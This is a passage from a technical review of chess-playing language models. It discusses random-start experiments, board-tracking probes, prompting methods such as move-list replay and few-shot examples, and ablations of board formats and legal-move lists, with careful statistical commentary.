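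Karvonen also ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the intervention, because the probe was trained on human games and could only label a game low-skill or high-skill, even if it resembled neither.

Random moves often leave one side far ahead, which might pull every player's score towards 50%. A reader raised this in the comments on Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, and Karvonen tested it by playing two levels of Stockfish against each other. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. The models' collapse is therefore not a general effect of random starts.

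In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, Karvonen leaves open why the vector did not restore the other half. The models may struggle with games so unlike their training data, or they may have further ability that a better intervention would uncover. Adding one vector is a crude method because too small a multiple does nothing and too large a multiple makes the model print random characters.

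Unfamiliar positions probably account for some of it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a 9-million-parameter chess network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. The network's Lichess rating was 2054 in normal blitz and 1539 in the shuffled version. It reads a FEN rather than a list of moves, so it can't infer from earlier bad moves that the players are weak. Ratings from the two variants may not be comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 500 points. Karvonen's random starts changed both the history and the kind of position, whereas Carlini's proof games changed only the history.

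### How well models keep track of the board

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found better support for the lost-board explanation. They trained a somewhat larger model on the same 16 million Lichess games, but in UCI notation, and counted the games in which it chose an illegal move. Against an opponent that moved at random, this happened in 10.7% of games after normal openings, and in 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5% after 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves. They conclude that the model has not learned the true rules for how moves change the board.

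These figures are for whole games, so the error rate per move is much lower. If the model makes 60 moves in a game, a 49.5% chance of at least one illegal move means about 1.1% per move. The opponent's later play also mattered. When the opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability, the share of games with an illegal move was 28.7% after normal openings and 20.3% after 20 random moves. It exceeded the rate for normal openings only after 60 random moves, when it reached 35.1%. Some of the initial dip may come from lopsided games ending sooner. Still, 20 random moves, the number Karvonen used, don't seem to be enough to stop a model of this kind from tracking the board if normal play follows.

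An illegal move doesn't always mean that the model has lost track of the position. Balogh and Jelasity had one opponent choose its moves to maximize the errors of a probe that reads the board position from the model. About 80% of the illegal moves that the Lichess-trained model played against this opponent were also illegal on the probe's board, so the model contained enough information to rule those moves out but played them anyway. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their models, the board information a probe can extract has no causal role in the choice of move.

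Karvonen had found the opposite. Erasing a piece from the larger model's internal representation of the board, without changing the text, raised the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. The results may differ because Karvonen mostly edited the middle layers, where the board can be read most accurately, while Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer.

Testing on human games may also overstate how well models track the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several kinds of network to output the full position after every move. Scores on human games largely levelled off at 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, the networks' scores still differed at the largest size tested, about 43 million, so some of the accuracy on human games probably comes from familiar positions.

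Ordinary transpositions should cause less trouble than absurd histories. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared the internal states of a small chess model when different move orders led to the same board. The states were far more alike than those for unrelated positions, and increasingly so in deeper layers. They describe the model's representation as independent of the path, but it would be more accurate to call the states similar, because they were not identical and could retain some trace of the history. They used only positions that at least ten sequences in their sample of games had reached, which excludes anything like a proof game.

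### Acher's random openings and random opponent

Acher's games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggest that random opening moves do little harm, at least to the legality of the model's later moves. *Debunking the Chessboard* includes 73 games against Stockfish that began with ten random moves, and the model played 71 of them without an illegal move. That is a 3% failure rate, compared with 16% for games from the normal start, but most of the failures from the normal start were premature results such as "1-0", unfinished promotions or comments. Excluding those, Acher puts the normal-start rate at 1.4% of games. Two failures in 73 games are too few to show whether random openings raise that rate.

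Acher did not calculate a rating for these games because the random moves usually left one side clearly ahead. So these games don't show whether the model played worse, which Carlini and Karvonen did measure.

In another 61 games, the opponent moved at random throughout. The model completed 45 of these legally, winning 44 and drawing one by repetition. In 13 of the other 16, it wrote a promotion without naming the new piece, as in "hxg8=", and in three it started a comment. It did not move a piece in a way the rules forbid in any of the 61 games.

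Winning 44 of 45 games against a random opponent is weak evidence of strong play, because almost any model that makes legal moves can beat one. GPT-4 scored 58.5 out of 59 in its legal games against the same opponent, but its rating against Stockfish was only 1305. Because both models scored close to the maximum, this test could not detect a drop of several hundred Elo points.

A model's moves can get worse while remaining legal. Records of weak games, like those of strong games, contain only legal moves, so a model that switches from predicting masters to predicting beginners would choose worse moves but need not break the rules more often. A slightly wrong picture of the board can have the same effect. A typical middlegame position has dozens of legal moves and perhaps one or two good ones, so misplacing a pawn leaves most moves legal but can easily change which one is best. Karvonen similarly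 notes that editing the board by changing a random piece would leave most existing legal moves legal. Acher's 71 legal games are thus compatible with both of Carlini's explanations.

### Why a random opponent is not neutral

Testers often use a random player as the simplest baseline. In a LessWrong discussion, *What Is the Most Impressive Game LLMs Can Play Well?*, one participant cited results in which most language models mainly drew against one, and even the best, o1-preview, won only 47% of its games. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected to this baseline, suspecting that the random moves change the "implied persona", meaning the kind of player the model imitates based on the game so far. If so, the opponent's senseless moves lead the model to play badly too, and the low score is weak evidence of its ability.

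The other participant replied that a strong player should easily beat a random one, and quickly found such a game on Reddit. If the training data contained many games like that, random moves by one side would be a cue to play well. But chess datasets probably contain very little random play, especially with a minimum rating like the one for GPT-4's games. A minimum rating also complicates Gwern's argument, since a model trained only on games that met it would have seen few weak players to imitate.

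Acher's results count somewhat against the objection for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which kept winning against random moves. But only the opponent played randomly in those games, so the record also included the model's own good moves, whereas Karvonen's random starts used random moves for both sides. The objection also depends on whether the prompt includes the earlier moves. The harness used by Kolasani and colleagues leaves them out, so any hint of weak play has to come from the position itself.

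No one seems to have repeated Carlini's proof-game test on a newer model. *Game Arena* (2026) started models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, o3 and GPT-5.2 from 20 popular openings of one move by each side, and their ranking stayed about the same. Those histories are normal, so the test mainly rules out dependence on a few favourite openings. Acher, in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, got both models to make an illegal move with a simple four-move sequence, but one sequence chosen to cause a failure doesn't show how often such failures occur. In *ChessArena* (2025), giving or withholding the past moves changed the results by 1% to 5%, but the moves came from ordinary play rather than from absurd routes to the same position.

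## Small trials with chat models: replaying the move list and giving examples

Carlini and Acher got their best chess from a completion model, but most people who tried playing chess with a language model in 2023 used ChatGPT, a chat model. Its illegal moves soon became a running joke. A few users found that it did much better if they sent it the whole game so far with every message, which this report calls move-list replay. Each of them based this on a handful of games. In trials in November 2024, the model wrote out the whole list itself.

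### Two prompts for ChatGPT in 2023

One blogger had ChatGPT, running its default GPT-3.5 model, play 19 games of 30-minute chess on Chess.com, where it reached a rating of 1402. The prompt told the model that it was a chess grandmaster playing white or black and should win in as few moves as possible. It also said that the model would be given the move sequence and should reply with its next move and no explanation. The blogger sent the full sequence on every turn and treated any illegal move as a resignation. ChatGPT won 11 games, lost six and drew two. One game lasted 61 moves without an illegal move.

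A LessWrong post from the same year, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, used almost the same instructions, which its author calls the "magic prompt" and traces to an anonymous comment on Hacker News. ChatGPT is again a grandmaster who should win quickly. It receives the "current game score" (the record of the game) before each move, and must reply with the move alone, in algebraic notation. The author put its strength at about 1000 Elo and saw its play break down after 20 to 30 moves. The post includes every game the author played with GPT-3.5:

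| Prompt | White player | Outcome for ChatGPT, playing Black |
|---|---|---|
| Magic prompt | The author, with a bizarre opening | Gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish level 1 (about 850) | Gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish level 2 (about 950) | Illegal move on move 33, when two queens and a rook ahead |
| Magic prompt | Stockfish level 3 (about 1050) | Illegal move on move 20, with even material |
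| Ordinary conversation | The author, with an unconventional opening | Could not find a legal move by move 8 |
| Ordinary conversation | Stockfish level 1 | Could not find a legal move by move 14 |

With only six games, the comparison suggests, but is far from proving, that the prompt affects how long ChatGPT keeps making legal moves. If the prompt made no difference, the two conversational games would still be the first two to break down about one time in 15. The conversational games ended so early that the comparison gives almost no evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's moves.

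The games also cannot show which part of the magic prompt helped, because it assigned a role, set a goal, banned commentary and supplied the full move list each time. The author credits the move list, since a complete record looks more like the games in the training data than a conversation with one move per message does. That is a plausible guess, but nobody tested it by, for example, playing games with the role and no move list.

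The ratings are even less reliable. The same model with nearly the same prompt was rated 1402 in one report and about 1000 in the other. Chance explains some of the gap, since the formula used for Acher's headers gives a 95% margin of roughly ±160 points for a score of 12 points from 19 games. The two reports also measured strength differently. Chess.com uses Glicko, a rating system related to Elo, and a new account's rating still depends partly on its starting value. The LessWrong author took the Stockfish ratings from conflicting sources and calls them "super approximate".

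How illegal moves are scored matters as much as any of this. If the two games against Stockfish in which ChatGPT played an illegal move count as losses, it gets one point from three games and a rating of about 830. If those games are scored by the position on the board, as a win and a draw, it gets 2.5 points and a rating of about 1230. The scoring rule alone therefore changes the estimate by about 400 points, and the sample of only three games adds further uncertainty.

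A few games can still show that something is possible. One long legal game in an unfamiliar opening is enough to refute the common belief that ChatGPT couldn't play a legal game of chess. In the game that ended on move 19, the LessWrong author counted at least six black pieces that contributed to the checkmate. Memorized openings would not have got the model that far. But measuring how many Elo points a prompt adds takes many games with the prompt and many without it, and neither report has them.

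The reports also differ on GPT-4. The blogger tried two games with it and saw many illegal moves. The LessWrong author first found that GPT-4 needed the magic prompt to play legally, but on trying again months later found that it could play for a long time without the prompt. In one such game it chatted throughout and gave checkmate on move 24, but did not recognize that the game was over. The author published only some of the GPT-4 games. OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT during 2023, so the two people may have tested different versions, and a prompt that is necessary for one version may be unnecessary a few months later.

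### When the move list takes over

*Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board* describes a trial from early 2023, before either of these reports. Witten gave a list of 14 moves to Bing's chat assistant, which users knew as Sydney, and it continued the game for both sides. In further trials, it quite reliably suggested legal moves up to about move 30, but when asked to write out the position, it sometimes left out pieces or invented them.

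Chat models often wrote moves for both sides. The Chess.com blogger noticed that ChatGPT became more likely to return a whole sequence of moves as the game got longer. Once it wrote ten moves that ended in its own checkmate, and the blogger had to start a new chat. GPT-4 did something similar against Stockfish level 3 from move 29. One would expect this if a long move list makes a chat model more likely to keep adding moves and less likely to follow the instruction at the top. The same tendency to continue the list may help the model find good moves.

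The breakdown after 20 to 30 moves has a different cause. The LessWrong author got the same failures after pasting the moves so far into a fresh chat, so the problem wasn't that the chat had grown too long for the model to read. A commenter on the same post offered a better explanation. The last move that mentions a piece usually gives its current square, so a move list comes close to showing the position. Later in the game, many pieces have moved several times and others have been captured, so the last mention is no longer reliable.

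Another user reported in May 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could follow a game to any depth if the prompt presented it in exactly the right form. GPT-3.5 answered one position 17 times without an illegal move. However, the prompts listed the legal moves along with the FEN, so the model only needed to copy one of them. The user also supplied the game's history and a description of the position, and changed all of these together, so the result can't show that the move history made the difference.

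### Dynomight's first test

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight described a broader trial in the post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Dynomight matched a range of models, from small open ones to OpenAI's newest, against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Almost all lost badly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model from Slatton's and Carlini's trials, which played at the level of a strong amateur.

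According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model got the same prompt, which described it as a chess grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard notation. Hackaday explains the odd result by saying that instruct models do better with instructions because their makers trained them to follow instructions. This can't be right as it stands, because OpenAI's chat models also had plenty of that training and lost.

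The set-up kept illegal moves out of the games, but it did so in two ways. For the open models, Dynomight generated the legal moves and used a grammar, a filter that blocks any token that cannot lead to one of them. OpenAI's models didn't support this, so Dynomight asked up to ten times and played a random legal move if all ten answers failed. If a model gives move $m$ the probability $P(m)$, repeated sampling until a legal move appears amounts to choosing from

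$$P'(m) = \frac{P(m)}{\sum_{m' \in L} P(m')},$$

where $L$ is the set of legal moves. A model that puts 95% of its probability on illegal moves therefore plays according to the remaining 5%, which may contain little useful information.

The grammar can do worse than this because it works token by token. Suppose a model's most likely move is Nxd5, but no knight can reach d5. The grammar allows the N because some other knight move is legal, then forces the model to finish with a square it gave a low probability, even though a bishop move had a higher probability. Repeated sampling avoids this problem but plays a random move when every try fails. If each try fails independently 80% of the time, ten tries all fail about 11% of the time, or roughly four times in 40 moves. At a 50% failure rate, this would happen about once in 1,000 moves. Real retries are not independent, so the true numbers may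 be higher.

A reader on Hacker News complained that Dynomight never said how often the models tried illegal moves. The complaint is fair because the results don't separate poor legal moves from failures to produce a legal move. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, points to an evaluation by Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. Dynomight's harness would have scored some of those games differently.

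Open models played "much, much worse" when the prompt ended with a space, as in `1. e4 e5 2. `, than when it ended with the full stop. The likely reason is that many models treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so in training the next token after "2." would usually begin with a space. If the prompt already contains the space, the model has to start the move with a token that rarely appears in that position.

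Dynomight considered four explanations for the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the other models: the size of the underlying model, the amount of chess in its training data, its architecture, and competition between chess and other kinds of data. Chat training alone could not explain the results, because the open base models (models before any chat training) also played badly. The shared prompt may have handicapped them, though, since game records don't normally begin with a request to a grandmaster. Rauno had assumed that base models were generally decent at chess, and was surprised that the gap between base and chat versions was much smaller outside the GPT family.

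### Three examples and a repeated game

In a second post about a week later, Dynomight tested only OpenAI's models and varied how the prompt presented the game. The main result was that, as Willison reports, extensive work on the prompt made GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading chat models, play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two changes to the prompt helped most.

The first change was to add three few-shot examples, each with a list of moves as the input and a valid next move as the output. An example might pair `1. e4 e5 2.` with `Nf3`. Willison calls the improvement a huge boost. Three examples are too few to teach chess, and GPT-4o had surely seen openings like these many thousands of times, so the examples must have helped it use an ability it already had.

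The examples could have improved GPT-4o's play in several ways. They show that the answer should be just a move in the right notation. They also show that the reply should continue the move list, which is easy to miss when the list is inside a message. And if the sample moves are good, they may suggest that good moves are expected. Replacing them with legal but terrible moves would test this last explanation. If GPT-4o still improved as much, the examples would be helping mainly by showing the format.

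Dynomight wrote these examples by hand, whereas later researchers have used algorithms to choose theirs. One commenter suggested filling the prompt of GPT-4.5, a chat model that OpenAI released in early 2025, with complete games by grandmasters, since its context has room for many. This would combine few-shot prompting with the idea behind Carlini's header. Another commenter doubted that it would help a chat model, which might already be trying to play well.

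The second change was what Dynomight called regurgitation. The model first repeats the entire game and then adds its own move. Given the opening above, it would normally answer with

```
Nf3
```

and with regurgitation it answers with

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

The harness keeps only the last move of the answer. The earlier moves were already in the user's message, so repeating them gives the model no new information.

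Best of AI's summary of the second post lists a third improvement, fine-tuning, which means training the model further on sample games. According to the summary, fine-tuning helped "without examples", which suggests that the gains from fine-tuning and examples did not simply add up. One reason to expect this is that the model learns from both what kind of answer should follow a list of moves, so after fine-tuning it has less to gain from three more demonstrations. Examples and regurgitation overlap less, because the examples can also demonstrate how to repeat the game. None of the changes brought a chat model fully up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

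The details of fine-tuning also matter. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports much better results for gpt-3.5-turbo when the game came in one block than when it alternated between user and assistant messages. Dynomight found that including a list of the legal moves in the prompt made play worse.

From these results Dynomight concluded that OpenAI trains its base models on more or better chess games than the makers of open models do, and that OpenAI's recent base models would play excellent chess if anyone could use them in completion mode. The first claim fits what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's training data. The second is hard to check because the public gets only the chat versions. GPT-4o's improvement shows that chat training had not erased its ability to play, but it doesn't explain the remaining gap, part of which may come from a difference between the base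 models.

### Why writing out the moves could help

Consider what a chat model sees when it has to answer with a single move. The instructions come first, followed by the moves in the user's message. Then come special markers that close that message and open the model's reply. In a PGN file, the next move comes straight after the previous one. Here, the markers come between them and make a conversational reply more likely. If $c$ is the instructions, $x$ the moves and $t$ the markers, the model has to estimate

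$$P(m \mid c, x, t).$$

With regurgitation, the model writes $x$ again before it gets to $m$. The probability of the full answer is

$$P(x, m \mid c, x, t) = P(x \mid c, x, t)\,P(m \mid c, x, t, x).$$

The first factor on the right is a copying task, which language models are good at, and the instruction to repeat the game makes the copy the obvious answer. The second factor is the choice of the new move. By then the text just before that move is an unbroken game record, much as it was in pretraining, so the most natural continuation is the next move of the game. The markers are still in the context, but the whole repeated game now separates them from the new move.

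Replaying the move list restores the text immediately around the move, but it can't remove the conversation from the start of the context or undo what chat training did to the weights. This would explain why a chat model can come close to a completion model without matching it.

The copying has to be accurate. A model that copies each move correctly 99.9% of the time will reproduce a list of 78 moves without a mistake about 92% of the time. Otherwise, it continues a slightly different game and may choose a move that makes no sense in the real one. A harness could check the copied list against the real game and ask again if they differ.

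The method is also expensive. A model playing White writes one move on its first turn, three on its second and five on its third. Over 40 turns this comes to

$$1 + 3 + 5 + \cdots + 79 = 40^2 = 1600$$

moves, compared with 40 if it writes only its own. Later requests also include a longer and longer list to read.

### More computation or a more familiar text

A second possible explanation is that the extra writing gives the model more computation before it chooses a move. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so an answer with 200 tokens before the move allows far more computation than one that begins with the move. Repeating the game may also help because the model can then process each move with the whole game in context. When it reads the fifth move in the user's message, it can use only what came earlier, but when it writes that move in its reply, it can also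 use the moves that followed.

The LessWrong post suggests a similar idea about the magic prompt. Each new message repeated moves already in the conversation, and the model might be storing a picture of the board at every point in the list. The repeated moves would then work somewhat like filler tokens, which add no information but let a model do more computation. With this prompt, the user repeated the list, and the model still had to begin its reply with the move.

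A game described in the comments on the same post is weak evidence against the idea that any extra text helps. A commenter had GPT-3.5 keep a FEN up to date during play. The model had trouble from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7 and was making many by about move 13, which is close to what the author saw in the conversational games. The FEN gave the model more tokens to work with and a summary of the board, but apparently didn't help. However, this was only one game, and a FEN with mistakes can mislead the model in a way that an accurate copy of the moves cannot.

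Dynomight's trials don't show whether regurgitation helps because the model processes the game twice or because familiar text comes just before the move. A fairly simple way to test this would be to put the move list in the user's message twice and ask for only the next move. The model would then process the game a second time with the first copy already in its context, but its move would still come right after the markers. If this worked as well as regurgitation, the second pass would be the better explanation. If it helped little, the benefit would probably come from the familiar text. Another check would be to have the model repeat the game in UCI notation, which records the same moves but looks less like an ordinary PGN file.

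Both the examples and the repeated game make it clearer what a valid answer looks like, so they may also have led to fewer unusable replies. In a harness that retries and then substitutes a random move, this alone would improve the results, even if the model's choice among legal moves stayed the same. Illegal-move rates for each prompt would show how much of GPT-4o's gain came from this.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

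Nobody seems to have repeated Dynomight's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is an informal trial in which one player sent GPT-4.5 both the PGN and the FEN on every move. The model came out of the opening with a much better position, but later drifted into a losing endgame and then suggested illegal moves. The player did not test either format alone.

The larger benchmarks were built for other purposes. Kolasani and colleagues tell the model in their opening message that it is a professional chess player. The message includes a sample command but no worked chess examples. Their harness leaves out the earlier moves, so the model has no move list to repeat.

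Reasoning models may have made the trick partly unnecessary, because they can write out the game or the board in their chain of thought without being told to. *ChessArena* includes a blindfold mode, in which models play without seeing the position. In this mode, reasoning models such as Doubao-Seed-1-6-thinking always tried to reconstruct the board before choosing a move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not do so explicitly but could still analyse the game to some extent. Blindfold play remained too difficult for most of the models tested, so being able to write at length was not enough for them to keep track of the pieces.

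## Full-game ablations: board drawings, legal-move lists and past moves

The small trials with ChatGPT and GPT-4o mostly changed several things at once. Kolasani and colleagues varied the parts of their set-up more systematically and had two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, play whole games under each version. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting.

By default, the model plays Black, sees no past moves and has three commands: view the board, view the legal moves, and make a move. The board is drawn in Unicode chess symbols such as ♞, and the legal moves are listed in UCI notation. A model could pick a move from that list without viewing the board.

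The opponent moves at random, but most chat models couldn't beat it. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because they failed to give usable commands.

For the ablations, each model played 30 games per setting. The scores are percentages of the available points.

| Setting | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Unicode board and legal moves on request | 73.3 | 61.7 |
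| Board always in the prompt | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Board and legal moves both in the prompt | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| ASCII board instead of Unicode | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| FEN instead of Unicode | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| FEN, and no legal moves | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| Default plus past moves | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Board, legal moves and past moves in the prompt | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| Default, but playing White | 83.3 | 78.3 |

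### What 30 games can show

Kolasani and colleagues report these scores without error bars, but their larger samples of default games allow an estimate. Their percentages imply that o4-mini won 32 of 74 default games, drew 41 and lost one, while Grok won 10 of 52, drew 41 and lost one. Nearly all the points the two models dropped were therefore in draws, and neither lost a game by failing to give a usable command. Of Grok's 41 draws, 33 came from reaching the 100-move limit. Against such a weak opponent, the score probably measures mainly whether a model that is far ahead can finish the game.

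Draws make the results less noisy than a plain count of wins and losses. If a model wins a fraction $w$ of $n$ games and draws the rest, its score has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

A score of 73.3% without losses means 14 wins and 16 draws, with a standard error of 4.6 points. As long as losses are rare, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the default and another setting is about 10 to 12 points for either model.

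For o4-mini, the gains from FEN (22 points), from adding the legal moves to the prompt (20) and from adding both the board and the legal moves (23) are far outside that margin. They are large enough to be convincing even though the table allows 18 comparisons with the default, about one of which would pass a 5% test by chance. The 15-point gain from the ASCII board is also outside the margin, but the evidence for it is weaker. The 10-point gain from always showing the board is within the margin.

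None of the changes to Grok's board format made a measurable difference. Putting everything in the prompt added 10 points, which is within the margin of error. However, the gain is 13 points when compared with Grok's 58.7% in the larger default sample. That is just outside the margin, so there may well be a modest benefit.

Grok gained more from playing White (17 points) than from any change of notation. Moving first can't easily explain this by itself. Kolasani and colleagues put its value at 35 Elo points elsewhere in the paper, and it should hardly matter against an opponent that plays random moves. Perhaps Grok reads a position better from White's side, the usual viewpoint in chess diagrams.

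### Unicode, ASCII and FEN

An ASCII board and a Unicode board contain the same information, so if o4-mini's gain from ASCII is real, it must come from the characters themselves. ASCII boards use the same piece letters as FEN, whereas Unicode chess symbols are rarer in ordinary text, and a model may have to read each one as several tokens. FEN's further gain of 7 points over ASCII could be due to chance.

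The formats were not perfectly separate, because the error message for an illegal move included the position as a FEN in every setting. A model that tried an illegal move after misreading the Unicode board therefore received the position again in another notation. Without this help, the differences between formats might have been larger.

Kolasani and colleagues take the gains from putting information in the prompt as a sign that the models have trouble choosing between commands. This can't be the whole explanation for o4-mini, because it scored 95.0% with FEN while still having to use all three commands. Its main problem may have been reading the Unicode drawing. A list of legal moves would also help with that, since each move shows where one of the model's own pieces stands. For example, g8f6 shows that it has a piece on g8. That would explain why o4-mini did nearly as well with the legal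 moves in the prompt as with FEN, even though the board was still in Unicode.

### The wrong baseline for legal moves

When Kolasani and colleagues took away the command for legal moves, they also replaced the Unicode board with a FEN, because a drawing doesn't show castling or en passant rights, which a player can otherwise work out from the legal moves. In this run, o4-mini scored 86.7%, compared with 73.3% by default. In the main text they describe this as an increase and suggest that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning, but the change in board format may also have contributed.

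The proper baseline is therefore the FEN setting with legal moves available, in which o4-mini scored 95.0%. Switching to FEN added 21.7 points, and removing the legal moves then took away 8.3. Kolasani and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix, where they describe the same result as a decrease. The net gain of 13 points is easy to mistake for the effect of removing the legal moves, because it looks statistically significant and the 8-point loss does not. Thirty games are too few to rule out that o4-mini lost nothing from having to work out the legal moves itself.

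Grok's score fell to 36.7%, from 63.3% with FEN or 61.7% by default, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. The drop is too large to be chance even if Grok drew none of its games, which would make the margin of error as wide as possible (about 19 points). A score of 36.7% means at least eight more losses than wins. Random moves very rarely lead to checkmate, so Grok probably lost most of these games by failing to produce a legal move.

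### Adding past moves

Kolasani and colleagues left past moves out of the default prompt because engines can choose a move from the position alone, and because the longer prompt made some models worse at following instructions in early trials.

Adding the full list of past moves in UCI notation raised Grok's score by 13 points, slightly more than the margin of error, and o4-mini's by only 3. Blunders fell much more clearly, from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok's moves and from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's. Thirty games contain well over a thousand moves by the model, so chance is unlikely to explain such large drops.

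o4-mini avoided many blunders yet hardly scored better, which may be partly because of how Kolasani and colleagues count blunders. They treat any forced checkmate as worth 1,000 centipawns, or a 97.5% chance of winning. A model that misses a forced mate but is still 900 centipawns ahead loses only about one percentage point, far below the 30 that make a blunder. It can therefore keep missing mates until the move limit and draw the game without any of those misses counting as a blunder.

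When the prompt already included the board and legal moves, adding past moves slightly lowered both models' scores, though the differences were well within what chance could produce. For o4-mini, this fits the idea that extra information helps mainly when the board drawing is hard to read. That idea fits Grok less well, since Grok did no better with FEN than with the Unicode board.

Both models blundered less when the prompt included past moves, even though half of those moves were random. Gwern worried that a random opponent leads a model to imitate a bad player, but seeing the random moves does not seem to harm at least these two reasoning models.

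*ChessArena* has a comparable test on single positions. It gave GPT-4.1, a chat model, a FEN with or without past moves and measured how often the model's move was legal and how often it was one of Stockfish's top three.

| Past moves added to the FEN | Legal, no list of legal moves | Top three, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 28.4% | 98.2% | 25.0% |
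| In UCI notation | 70.2% | 26.2% | 97.2% | 29.0% |
| In PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% | 97.0% | 28.7% |

*ChessArena* sums up these effects as 1% to 5%, but when the prompt had no list of legal moves, adding past moves in PGN raised the legal-move rate by 7 points and the top-three rate by 6. Adding the same moves in UCI notation did little. The model had the position in every case, so the gain probably came from the notation, and *ChessArena* suggests that PGN is closer to what the model saw in training. When the prompt included the list, both notations helped about equally.

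*ChessArena* includes the last ten moves in its full games because, without them, the models often repeated positions until the game ended in a draw. They can't detect repetition from a FEN alone. This rarely happens against a random mover, whose moves keep changing the position.

### Do lists of legal moves help?

A list of legal moves can reduce a model's illegal answers but worsen its choice of move. Dynomight found that a list made OpenAI's models play worse, whereas Grok could hardly play without one. These results come from two harnesses that treat illegal moves very differently. In Dynomight's first test, an illegal answer never lost the game outright, because the harness eventually substituted a random legal move. If Dynomight's second test worked the same way, a list could prevent little harm, and any damage it did to the choice of move would show up in the results.

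Researchers now often include the list. The example prompts in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) contain a FEN, all the legal moves and an instruction to select exactly one. Junkin and Nathanson compared six prompts for models without chess training and got the best results by casting the model as a grandmaster and restricting it to the listed moves. All six prompts contained the list, so the comparison doesn't measure the list's effect. The lists were also in SAN, so a model could find a mate in one just by looking for the # sign.

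*ChessArena* tested the legal-move list directly. Each model chose a move in the same 1,000 positions with and without the list, and could write out its reasoning first. A move counted as a hit if it was one of Stockfish's top three, and an illegal move counted as a miss. Choosing a legal move at random scored a hit 14.8% of the time. The last column shows how much a model would gain, at that rate, if the list only turned its illegal answers into random legal ones.

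| Model | Legal, without → with list | Top three, without → with list | Top three expected if the extra legal moves were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% → 97.5% | 29.3% → 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% → 99.6% | 18.2% → 26.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% → 89.8% | 17.0% → 24.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 96.2% | 2.1% → 13.4% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% → 100.0% | 23.7% → 32.7% | 26.3% |
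| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% → 99.4% | 40.5% → 37.6% | 42.6% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% → 99.6% | 62.0% → 58.7% | 62.2% |

With the list of legal moves, every model that had struggled to play legally could do so, but the list's effect on move quality varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 improved more than they would have by picking from the list at random, so they seem to have chosen sensibly. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from almost never playing a legal move to playing about as well as the random player.

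GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found fewer good moves with the legal-move list, although more of their moves were legal. Each drop was about 3 points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 positions. *ChessArena*'s puzzle test gives clearer evidence of a drop for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 1,008 Lichess puzzles, and a model had to find every move of the solution. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it. On the easiest puzzles, rated 200 to 600, its score fell from 44.1% to 18.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 19.9% to 14.0%. o3's fell from 58.6% to 55.6%, which could be chance.

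DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B each scored about 2 points higher on the puzzles with the legal-move list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are identical with and without it in all seven difficulty bands, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.

In full games, the list helped even the models that did worse with it on puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating on *ChessArena*'s own scale was 1819 with the list and 1616 without, and GPT-4.1's was 1686 with it and 1623 without. These ratings are too uncertain for either difference to be conclusive, but the forfeits are stronger evidence. Without the list, Gemini forfeited 11 of its 28 games because it couldn't produce a legal move in the right format after several tries. With the list, it forfeited none of 18. GPT-4.1 forfeited 34 of 106 games without the list and 12 of 182 with it. Illegal moves do more damage in games than in puzzle tests,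 because repeated failures on a single move lose the whole game, however good the earlier moves were, while an illegal answer to a puzzle loses only that puzzle.

### Why the effect differs between models

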